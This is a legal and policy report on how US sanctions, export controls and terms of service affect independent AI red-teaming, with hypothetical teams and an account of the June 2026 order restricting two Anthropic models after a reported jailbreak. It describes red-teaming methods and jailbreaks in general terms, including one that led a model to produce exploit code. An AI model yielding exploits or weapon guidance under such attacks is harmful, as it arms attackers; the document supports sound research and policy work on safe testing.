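# Legal risks to independent AI safety research and red-teaming under sanctions and export rules

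## What independent safety research involves and which rules can reach it

Independent AI safety research is the testing, auditing or study of AI systems by people the developer does not employ or direct. Much of it is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its dangerous abilities and the gaps in its safeguards. University labs, non-profits and lone researchers do this work, often with colleagues from other countries and sometimes on models released by Chinese companies.

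United States sanctions limit dealings with certain foreign people and organisations, and export controls limit which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country or reach foreigners inside it. Export controls began mainly to manage the spread of weapons, and Congress later extended them to commercial products with military uses. Their wording is broad enough to cover files, code and technical help, so an ordinary step in a safety test can need a government licence. The government has solid reasons for such rules. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, points out that foreign rivals can use American AI to build up their armed forces and economies. A file that shows how to break a model's safeguards could help such a rival, but it may also be how the developer first learns of the flaw.

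### How outside testers work

A project starts with access to a model. A closed model runs on the developer's servers, and a tester reaches it through a chat window or an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Both usually require an account. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines.

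*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) reviewed the policies of seven AI companies and described outside testing at the time. Most of it focused on Meta's Llama models, which researchers could download and attack without an account that a company could suspend, and on OpenAI's models, which were powerful and very widely used. Rigorous work often needs more than the text a model returns. Testers also want the scores it assigns to possible next words, a version from before its safety training, and a copy that does not change during the experiment, but closed systems rarely provide all three.

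Next the testers write prompts, by hand or with a program that generates them in bulk. Some prompts ask directly for forbidden material, and others are jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Outside researchers have found weak points in models' safeguards when prompts are in languages with little training data, and have shown that a customer can remove a model's safety training through the developer's customisation service.

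The testers then record each output, ideally with the model version and settings that produced it. When a closed system appears to refuse a request, an outsider often cannot tell whether a filter caught it, the model declined, or the interface cut the answer short. The record of a successful attack may contain working malware or part of a recipe for a weapon. Colleagues still need that record to grade the answers and repeat the test, so the testers put it in a shared folder or code repository.

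A team that finds a flaw reports it to the developer. Many companies publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets rules for outsiders who look for weaknesses. These policies usually ask researchers to keep the details confidential for an agreed period, commonly 90 days. The team then publishes its work. Longpre and colleagues found little agreement among researchers on how to do this. Some would release their prompts, others would release only their findings, and they disagreed on whether to warn the company beforehand.

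A licensing officer may see the same project as a series of transactions. Access can count as a service, sharing a folder as a transfer to everyone who can open it, and reporting a flaw as technical help to the company that receives the report.

### Terms of service, anti-hacking law and copyright

Testers already face legal risks from the companies whose models they study. In early 2024, the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaking and much of other adversarial testing. Companies could close a researcher's account without giving a reason. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generation company Midjourney. They withheld most details to protect the researchers, but described one case in which an artist who showed that Midjourney had a plagiarism problem repeatedly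 lost access without warning. They also reported that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax.

Researchers could also be sued under two federal statutes. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main anti-hacking law, allows suits over accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond it. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows suits against people who get round the technical locks on copyrighted works. It is legally unclear whether either statute covers a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards. In seeking dismissal of the *New York Times* copyright suit, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's probing of ChatGPT amounted to hacking. Both statutes also have criminal provisions. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, but its definition concerns security flaws and may not cover research into whether a model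 gives dangerous advice.

As a remedy, Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two voluntary promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed its disclosure policy. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, and would offer independent review and a proper appeal. Under their proposal, attackers could not gain protection just by calling themselves researchers, because protection would depend on conduct, which a court can examine afterwards. Anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure policy would get none. This works well for lawsuits but less well for accounts, because a company has to decide whether to cut off a suspicious user long before any court looks at the matter. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that universities or other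 trusted bodies vet researchers in advance.

In March 2024 over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support of safe harbours. By June, the Justice Department's computer-crime section had backed a copyright exemption for AI safety research, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), though the exemption would not have changed the anti-hacking statute. The companies made small changes. OpenAI widened its safe harbour to cover research on "model issues" and, in limited cases, academic work on model safety. Anthropic began paying outsiders for new jailbreaks that worked across many requests in high-risk fields such as biological weapons. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) still concluded in February 2025 that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, and it urged policymakers to require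 safe harbours if companies would not adopt them.

A developer can waive its own terms and promise not to sue, but it cannot waive sanctions or export rules. A researcher with the developer's written permission for a test may still need a government licence before sharing the results with a foreign colleague, if those results contain controlled technology.

### Sanctions, export controls and designations

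Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president restrict transactions after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers them. Its best-known instrument is the SDN List. OFAC blocks the property of everyone on that list, and US persons may not deal with them. The prohibition covers services as well as money, so it can apply to free technical help. OFAC can license otherwise forbidden dealings, either for one applicant or for everyone who meets stated conditions.

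Sanctions depend mainly on who the parties are, whereas export controls depend mainly on what is being transferred. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorises the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the regulations and grants licences. It keeps a list of controlled items, but an unlisted item may still need a licence because of who will receive it or how they will use it. BIS's Entity List names organisations to which nobody may send items subject to the EAR without a licence. The EAR also treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export.

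Cremean found that AI export controls have fallen mostly on hardware, and that the few controls on AI software are narrow. The EAR is therefore more likely to restrict an ordinary safety test because of a person or organisation involved than because the model is on a control list. This can change quickly, because BIS can send a company an is-informed letter, usually unpublished, requiring a licence for stated exports. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models also made it unclear how export rules treat access to a model.

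The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) are stricter and cover military items and technical data. Most chatbot tests are clearly not covered. A test of whether a model can help design a missile might be, because the test materials could contain controlled data.

A designation is a decision about a named company or person. Entries on the SDN List and the Entity List are designations enforced through sanctions and export rules. A supply-chain risk designation works through government purchasing instead. It lets a US agency exclude a supplier from its systems and contracts on national-security grounds, as the Pentagon sought to do with Anthropic. Under such a designation, a researcher who tests the supplier's model faces no fine and needs no export-style licence, but a lab with a defence contract may have to stop using the model in work under that contract. The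 State Department can also refuse visas to foreign researchers, which keeps them out of the country but doesn't make their research unlawful.

| | Sanctions | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | IEEPA | ECRA | Arms Export Control Act |
| Who acts | OFAC (Treasury) | BIS (Commerce) | Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (State) |
| What it restricts | Dealings with sanctioned persons and countries | Exports and releases of civil-military items, software and technology | Exports and releases of military items and technical data |
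| Licence possible | Yes, from OFAC | Yes, from BIS | Yes, from the State Department |
| Civil maximum per violation | $377,700 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater | $374,474 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater | $1,271,078 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater |
| Criminal maximum, wilful violations | $1 million and 20 years in prison | $1 million and 20 years in prison | $1 million and 20 years in prison |

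### Penalties and states of mind

The civil figures date from January 2025 and are listed in Baker McKenzie's *Annual Increase in Civil Monetary Penalties for OFAC, State, Commerce, and DOE*. They normally rise with inflation each year, but in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, the White House budget director, Vought (2026), told agencies to keep the 2025 levels because a government shutdown had prevented the collection of the necessary price data. The criminal maximum for the ITAR comes from Stony Brook University's compliance guidance. Research often involves no payment, so twice the transaction's value may be zero, and the fixed sum is then the maximum penalty for each violation. A team that sends controlled files on ten occasions could face ten such penalties.

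Civil liability does not require bad intent. Under IEEPA, the U.S. Code's *Penalties* (2023) section allows a civil penalty against "any person who commits an unlawful act" and does not mention knowledge or purpose. The criminal clause applies only to someone who acts "willfully", which generally means knowing that the conduct is unlawful. The same distinction applies under ECRA. A student who emails a controlled file to a colleague abroad without knowing that this is unlawful has probably committed no crime, but the student or the university may owe a civil penalty. If the university's export office had warned the student beforehand, prosecutors would have some evidence for a criminal case.

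Strict liability is liability without fault. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025) applies the term to a rule that extends Entity List restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed organisations. An exporter could break that rule by misjudging who owns its customer. BIS has suspended the rule until 10 January 2027, most recently through its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

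Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section for ECRA, some export offences require knowledge or intent, such as handling an item with knowledge that a violation has occurred, or acting with intent to evade the rules. The general prohibition has no such requirement. It also reaches anyone who causes, aids, permits or approves a forbidden act, which matters to a professor who signs off on a student's plan. Commerce must give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before it imposes a civil penalty.

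Actual penalties can fall far below the maximum. OFAC's enforcement guidelines, as updated in the Federal Register (2025), distinguish egregious cases from others and lower penalties for people who report their own violations. In a non-egregious case that the violator discloses, the starting point is half the transaction's value, capped at $188,850, which may be a small sum for unpaid research. In an egregious case that nobody disclosed, the starting point is the statutory maximum.

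A university that ships instruments abroad and runs joint laboratories could suffer more from losing its export privileges than from a fine. BIS can deny a violator those privileges, and after a criminal conviction the denial can last up to ten years and extend to people or organisations with close ties to the offender. Since a 2024 amendment, prosecutors have also had ten years to bring charges under IEEPA, which is longer than most doctoral students spend at the university where they did the work.

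### An invented team

Suppose a lab at a US university has three people on a project. The head of the lab is a US citizen, the postdoctoral researcher is Canadian, and the doctoral student is Chinese. The researcher and the student live in the United States on temporary visas. The deemed-export rule would not cover them if they were permanent residents, but neither is. None of the three appears on a government list.

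They want to find out whether two models will help a novice carry out a cyberattack. One is a closed US model, which they use through an ordinary paid account under the developer's standard terms. The other is an open-weight model whose Chinese developer is on the Entity List but not the SDN List. They download its weights from a public website and run it on the university's machines. All three write prompts and read the outputs in a shared folder, which the postdoctoral researcher also opens on visits home to Toronto. They plan to report any flaws to both developers and publish 90 days later.

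For the US model, the team needs to know whether the developer's terms allow the test, and whether the folder contains any technology that the Canadian or the Chinese member may not see without a licence. For the Chinese model, the direction of transfer also matters, because the Entity List restricts what people send to the developer. Downloading the weights is therefore legally different from sending back a detailed flaw report, even though a safety researcher would regard both as parts of the same job.

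## When sharing test prompts and results counts as an export

Whether the team's shared folder raises an export problem depends on what its files would let a reader do. The EAR regulate information only if it is "technology", which BIS defines as information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. Technology can take any form, including a manual, a photograph or a conversation. A spreadsheet showing that a model refused 40 of 50 requests is not technology, so the EAR do not restrict who may see it.

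Technology that is subject to the EAR does not always need a licence, because the requirement also depends on the country, the recipient and the intended use. For items on BIS's control list, the University of Washington's *General Technology Note* gives the basic rule that the controls apply to technology "required" for the item's development, production or use. "Required" covers only the portion of the information that is peculiarly responsible for the features that put the item on the list. A general account of how laboratories grow bacteria would not meet that test, but unpublished know-how for producing a listed pathogen might.

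The ITAR use a different term, technical data. *Technical data*, in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), defines it as information required for the design, development, production, operation, repair, testing or modification of defence articles, the military items on the US Munitions List. Classified information about those items also counts, as does software directly related to them. The definition excludes public-domain information and the general principles of science and engineering commonly taught in schools and universities.

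The ITAR also restrict "defence services". According to the text on CustomsMobile, a site that republishes trade regulations, these include helping or training foreign persons to design, test or use defence articles, whether in the United States or abroad. A US expert who taught a foreign colleague how to judge whether a weapon design would work could be providing such a service, even without sharing any files.

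Neither definition depends on who or what produced the information, so Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* concludes that a chatbot's answer can be controlled in the same way as an engineer's drawing. It reports that the Law Reform Institute, a US legal-policy organisation, asked models from four leading US developers plain questions about several categories of military items. An ITAR expert who had done classification work for the State Department helped assess the answers. Without any jailbreak, every model produced information that would likely count as technical data in at least one category. The institute did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct, and it kept the categories secret for security reasons, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the work. The tests were a proof of concept and do not show how often such outputs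 occur.

### Releases and deemed exports

Emailing technology abroad or carrying it there on a laptop is an export. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is also an export, called a deemed export. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a release happens when an inspection reveals the technology or source code to a foreign person, or when someone exchanges it with a foreign person in speech or writing. A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual such as a refugee. The deemed export rule does not cover object code, the compiled form that a machine runs.

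A file in a shared folder "reveals" nothing to a foreign colleague in the United States who has permission to open it but never does. But uploading the same file to a server abroad is an export even if nobody reads it, unless the sender encrypts it end to end to an approved standard and does not deliberately store it in a country under a US arms embargo. A researcher who shares a password, knowing that this will lead to an unauthorised release, needs the same permission as for sharing the contents.

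The two regimes also treat nationality differently. Under the EAR, a deemed export goes to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under the ITAR, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, it goes to every country whose citizenship the person holds or has held. A deemed export to a Chinese-born scientist who has become a Canadian citizen therefore goes to Canada under the EAR, but to both Canada and China under the ITAR.

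### Published information and fundamental research

Two exclusions in the EAR protect most academic work. The first covers "published" information, which the public can get with no restriction on passing it on, for example from a library or an open website. A draft paper also qualifies when its author sends it to co-authors, editors or reviewers, including foreign ones, and intends to make it public if a journal accepts it. The second covers technology that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national-security reasons.

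Confidential evaluations usually fall outside both exclusions. Developers often require the testers they hire to keep results secret, which is a proprietary restriction. BIS allows a sponsor to review a paper to protect patent rights or to catch its own confidential information, but a general right to block publication would defeat the fundamental research exclusion. That exclusion also does not cover controlled material that a team receives for the research. If a company gives a university a confidential file of such material, the file does not become fundamental research just because the university will publish its findings.

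The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's guidance, *Fundamental Research Exclusion*, adds that researchers lose the exclusion if they accept citizenship-based restrictions on who may join the team. A university that agreed, as a precaution, to a sponsor's request for a team of only Americans could therefore lose the exclusion, which had made that restriction unnecessary.

These rules fit poorly with careful disclosure. Anything a team posts online counts as published, but if the team decides to withhold a dangerous transcript, any technology in it becomes subject to the EAR under BIS's notes to the rule. The withheld material is also the most likely to need a licence.

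Results do not count as intended for publication while the researchers are bound by a publication restriction they accepted, but they qualify once it ends. A team under a developer's 90-day confidentiality rule may therefore lack the exclusion for research intended for publication when it most needs to discuss the flaw it found. The team has a better claim if it chooses to wait without being bound, because it remains free to publish.

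According to Just Security, a model trained on public text can still produce information that is not public, for three reasons. A model can combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published. The ITAR's public-domain rule covers only certain channels, such as bookshops and public libraries, so some material that counts as published under the EAR fails the ITAR test. And an answer written for one user is not distribution to the public, even if anyone may use the model.

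### One biological evaluation, step by step

Suppose a developer asks an outside team of biologists and red-teamers from several countries to test whether a new model could help someone produce a dangerous pathogen. The team's contract keeps the results confidential. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes the usual methods. Evaluators ask the model short factual questions, set it multi-step tasks and hold long conversations with it. They may also have it plan work on a harmless organism as a stand-in for a dangerous one.

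A test prompt that only asks a question seldom contains technology. But a prompt may contain controlled technology if, for example, a US biologist pastes in an unpublished laboratory procedure with a deliberate mistake to see whether the model can correct it. If it does, showing the prompt to a foreign colleague would be a release, even in the same room.

The team then records the model's output. If a US citizen runs the test and saves the output on a machine that only US persons can access, there is no release to a foreign person. If a Canadian runs it, the output reaches a foreign person as soon as it appears on the screen. Whether remote use of a model is itself an export is a separate dispute. Someone also has to decide whether the output is controlled. That can take a specialist hours, and the best specialist may be a foreign colleague who should not see the output until someone has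 decided.

Emailing a colleague in Toronto that the model gave useful help at three of five stages conveys a finding but no technology. Attaching the transcripts may make the email an export. A team can often avoid the problem by writing a general report for everyone and putting the transcripts in a restricted annex, though some members will then be unable to check the result.

The developer's engineers then have to fix the safeguard, which usually means studying the bad answers and testing a filter against them. Each foreign engineer who reads those answers is another possible recipient. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that one round of testing could need several authorisations from two agencies with different criteria.

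Whether sharing requires a licence depends on the recipient's nationality and on which regime applies. The EAR require no licence to share certain biological technologies with members of the Australia Group, a 43-member body, made up mostly of Western allies, that works against the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The ITAR apply to biological agents specifically designed or modified for military purposes. Their exemptions for Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia exclude controlled information about biological agents.

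| Who receives the controlled file | EAR, biological technology | ITAR, data on a military biological agent |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen or permanent resident in the US | No export | No export |
| Canadian citizen | Often no licence, as Canada is in the Australia Group | State Department authorisation |
| Citizen of a country outside the Australia Group | Usually a BIS licence | State Department authorisation |
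| Canadian citizen who once held another citizenship | Treated as an export to Canada | Treated as an export to both countries |

### Do the rules slow safety testing?

Bloomfield teaches law at Fordham University, and Khawam and Schnabel work at the Law Reform Institute, which ran the model tests described in Just Security. Their article starts from the premise that good biological evaluations need foreign experts. Many leading biosecurity experts come from Canada, the United Kingdom and the European Union. As an example, they cite a paper in *Science* that exposed a weakness in the screening of synthetic DNA orders and helped fix it. Its co-authors were at institutions in the United States, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

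Bloomfield and colleagues write that evaluation material can fall under export controls, that a first licence can take a month or more, and that competition pushes developers to finish evaluations within weeks. A developer whose material is controlled must then delay its release, restrict the test to Americans and accept a worse result, or risk breaking the law. They fear that some developers will respond by testing less.

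The article's premise about foreign experts is sound, but it supports the conclusion better under the ITAR than under the EAR. Canada, the United Kingdom and the EU states belong to the Australia Group, so many of the experts the article refers to can receive the relevant EAR technology without a licence. The licensing delay affects them mainly when a test involves military biology, but it affects experts from other countries under both regimes.

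The month's wait is also less of an obstacle for a developer that plans ahead, because both agencies can approve repeated transfers to named people over several years. An independent team that forms for one project benefits less from such an approval and may have no export lawyer to apply for it. The deadline of a few weeks comes from the developers' own release schedules, so an official could fairly reply that a company worried about biological weapons can wait a month, though Bloomfield and colleagues answer that foreign competitors may not wait.

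They also accept that export law does some good here. If a public model gives controlled biological information to a foreign user, the developer may be responsible for an unlicensed export, which is a strong reason to test the model's outputs beforehand. Just Security takes the same view of closed models and adds that a developer could not escape civil liability just by showing that the user had jailbroken the model. An exemption that removed this incentive to test as well as the paperwork could leave the public worse off.

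Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose narrow changes. BIS and the State Department would first publish guidance confirming that genuine biosecurity evaluations serve national security, explaining which licences suit them, and setting a deadline for the agencies' answers. The agencies would then create an EAR licence exception and a matching ITAR exemption for approved organisations. Foreign participants might have to come from specified low-risk countries, and the organisations would screen staff, keep records for the government and submit to audits. Bloomfield and colleagues also urge similar treatment for chemical, radiological and nuclear tests, which developers usually run at the same time.

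For allied experts, the ITAR exemption would matter most, because the EAR already give many of them access. A researcher working alone would have to join an approved organisation to benefit, and a Chinese student probably wouldn't benefit at all.

OpenAI has made a broader request, asking BIS and the State Department to issue general authorisations for exports and deemed exports connected with AI safety work on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and other sensitive topics, or to confirm that none was needed (Lehane, 2025). The aim was to let US companies test with vetted staff and avoid a lengthy licence process. In September 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had invited comments on regulatory reforms that would promote AI (OSTP, 2025). OpenAI's chief global affairs officer submitted the request in response on 27 October, the deadline for comments.

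Bloomfield and colleagues treat the request as a sign that the obstacle is real. It is some evidence, but Lehane gives no example of a test that OpenAI delayed or dropped, and a regulated company has an interest in lighter rules. The request also refers to companies, so an academic who tests a model without the developer's involvement might not benefit.

By mid-August 2026, neither agency had written OpenAI's request into the main EAR provisions. The rules on published information, fundamental research and deemed exports contained no exception for AI safety testing, and neither did the ITAR's definition of technical data. An agency could still have answered OpenAI privately, with a licence or an advisory opinion that would not appear in the regulations.

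### The ban on supporting weapons work

The EAR also restricts some activities by US persons even when they export nothing. The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* forbids them to "support" the design, development or production of chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world without a BIS licence. It places similar restrictions on support for nuclear explosives and missiles in many countries. Support includes any contract, service or employment that the person knows "may assist or benefit" such work. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) clarified that the licence requirement applies even when the items are not subject to the EAR.

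The ban on services for chemical and biological weapons used to be narrower. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), it covered work that a US person "knows will directly assist" such weapons, but the present rule requires only a possible benefit. BIS also defines knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and a person who deliberately avoids the facts can count as knowing them.

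For this rule, "U.S. person" includes anyone physically in the United States. A foreign student at an American university therefore counts as a U.S. person when she does the work herself, even though she counts as a foreign person when a colleague shows her a file.

Bloomfield and colleagues ask whether a tester who gets a model to describe steps towards a biological weapon has assisted in its design. They think the answer should be no, and the rule's text gives good grounds for that view. The rule covers support for weapons work, and a tester who reports a flaw so that the developer can fix it isn't supporting any. The argument would be weaker for a tester who passed a working answer to strangers and ignored signs of what they meant to do with it. Bloomfield and colleagues say BIS has not given explicit guidance, and they worry that researchers will avoid legitimate tests for fear of prison.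 A defendant might also argue that the rule's wording is too vague to enforce.

Researchers cannot safely rely on the usual exclusions here. No licence exception applies to the ban on supporting chemical and biological weapons, and the rule's exclusions for published information and fundamental research limit only its separate prohibitions on advanced chip manufacturing. BIS will refuse a licence if the support would make a material contribution to the weapon. A good-faith tester should be able to show that theirs would not, but would have to apply for a licence they may not need.

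### Intrusion software and bug reports

Tests of a model's hacking ability come under a different set of controls. BIS defines intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. The software must also extract or change data, or alter a program's normal execution so that it runs instructions from outside. Protective countermeasures are techniques meant to make code run safely, such as sandboxing, which confines a program to an isolated part of the machine.

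An ordinary jailbreak does not fit this definition well. A prompt that gets a model to answer a forbidden question is not a program, and it changes the model's reply without breaking into the computer running the model. Any exploit code the model writes in response may fit much better.

The control list covers software specially designed to generate, command or deliver intrusion software, and technology for developing intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. A team that published a chart of how often a model wrote working exploits would be safe. A program that had a model write exploits and then launched them at targets could be controlled, and so could a detailed, unpublished explanation of how to build a new exploit.

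Security researchers have already disputed which kinds of sharing export rules should cover. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods, added intrusion-software entries to its lists. BIS proposed rules to apply them in 2015, and researchers objected that the rules would hinder bug reporting. The Wassenaar states agreed on exemptions in 2017, and BIS adopted them in a rule that took effect in 2022.

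The technology controls now exclude vulnerability disclosure, which means identifying or reporting a vulnerability to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, so that it can be fixed. They also exclude exchanging information needed to respond to a cyber incident. Sending a controlled exploit to an outside colleague who has no part in the repair may fall outside these exclusions. License Exception ACE, which BIS created for cybersecurity items, permits many of the remaining transfers. It restricts transfers to government recipients in some countries and to private recipients in others, including China, and nobody may use it if they have reason to know that the recipient will attack systems without permission.

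This history helps the case for an AI evaluation exception because it shows that BIS can protect research without abandoning a control. The case would be harder to make for biology, because instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous even after a developer fixes the model that produced them, whereas a software company can usually patch a bug once researchers report it.

### The same transfers under EU and UK law

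The EU's Dual-Use Regulation and the UK's export rules also cover sending controlled technology electronically out of the EU or the UK. Their control lists overlap heavily with the American one, since all three follow the same international agreements. A tester in Paris who emails controlled results to Boston is exporting them, although general licences cover many transfers between allies.

The main difference is that neither system has a general deemed-export rule. A tester in London can normally show a file to a Chinese colleague in the same office without an export licence. But UK law restricts some transfers within the country when the sender knows that the material is likely to be used abroad for weapons of mass destruction, and both systems restrict technical assistance with such weapons. Both also exempt public-domain information and basic scientific research, defined as work that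 seeks new knowledge and has no specific practical aim. A test of a commercial product's safeguards might not qualify, even if the tester plans to publish everything.

Bloomfield and colleagues' remark about competitors in places without such legal hurdles is therefore only partly right for Europe. A mixed-nationality team in one European office has an easier time than a similar American team, but a team spread across several continents has to deal with export rules wherever it is based.

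### What the invented team may share

For the hypothetical team's cyberattack test, the intrusion-software controls matter more than the biological or military ones. All three members can share their prompts, scores and general findings, as well as answers that only repeat techniques already on public websites. It is less clear whether they can share files in which a model has produced a new exploit or explained how to build one.

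Even those files probably need no special licence while the team works in the United States. Canada is exempt from the usual licence requirement for this technology, so the postdoctoral researcher can probably open the folder without one even in Toronto, where doing so is an actual export. License Exception ACE allows deemed exports to Chinese nationals, so the student can probably read the files in the lab unless she is acting for a government body or the others have reason to expect misuse. If she opened them on a visit to Beijing, the team would be exporting to China itself, where the exception is much narrower.

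If the same three people had run the biological test, the Canadian could often have read technology controlled under the EAR without a licence, but the student would usually have needed one. Both would have needed State Department authorisation to read ITAR data.

The vulnerability-disclosure rule helps the team report flaws to the US developer. It helps less with reporting to the Chinese developer, because it lifts only the intrusion-software control and that developer is still on the Entity List. If the Chinese developer also served Chinese military intelligence, the ban on support by US persons could apply to the report.

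For day-to-day work, the team could adopt a technology control plan, which Just Security describes as an established practice in research universities and the defence industry. Such a plan specifies who may open which files and requires access logs and staff training. The team could keep new exploits in a separate, encrypted folder, which the student would not open while in China, and everything else in an ordinary shared folder.

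## When giving access to a model counts as an export

Careful file-sharing helps a team only if all its members are allowed to use the model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of them. On the broadest reading of that order, an export occurs when a server in the United States answers a question typed in Toronto, whatever the question is about.

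### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

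The government then learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives two versions of what happened on Friday 12 June. An official said the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government had called at 1 p.m., cited a national-security threat without explaining it, and given the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

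Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order was an is-informed letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), which draws on a copy of the letter, quotes this wording and reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed but gave no reason for the restrictions.

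According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the order covered sending a model out of the United States, moving it between foreign countries, transferring it within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. The last category included releases to Anthropic's own employees on work visas. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so that evening it shut off both models for everyone, including the Americans whose access the order did not restrict. Its other models stayed available.

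Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick eased the order. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that his second letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions named in an annex. It also exempted foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and Lutnick had decided appropriate safeguards were in place. He did not mention Fable 5.

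Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a third letter ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. The letter covered both models, although S&P Global (2026) later called the reversal partial. Anthropic itself still limited Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations while it discussed wider access with the government.

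### Two accounts of the flaw

The fullest public statement of the government's view came from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his account. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the export order as a last resort when Anthropic refused.

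Anthropic described a much smaller problem after reviewing the Amazon report with the government and Amazon. It said Fable 5 had identified a number of software vulnerabilities and had produced code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos 5.

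This comparison is good evidence of what the Amazon researchers obtained, although Anthropic ran it and outsiders cannot repeat it without the report. It is weaker evidence of what someone else might have obtained soon afterwards. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model, so an official could reasonably fear that one gap in its safeguards meant there were others.

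Before the release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private groups and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's own specialists thought well of safeguards that its secretary had treated as inadequate.

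Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call. He named CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. S&P Global's account of the hearing contains no findings from that evaluation, so the most detailed public evidence about the flaw comes from the company, which has the most to lose.

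HEAL Security reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, sided with Anthropic in an open letter urging Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Network defenders are well placed to judge what they lost when the models went offline. Their support is weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself, unless the signatories had seen the Amazon report.

The order can be defended even if the flaw turned out to be minor. Officials had to act before anyone had finished checking it, and the harm from a successful attack on a power grid can't be undone, while a developer can restore a hosted model in a day. Sacks said he hoped for a fix and a return to general release, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. Both came within three weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller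 AI system that screens requests and answers, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

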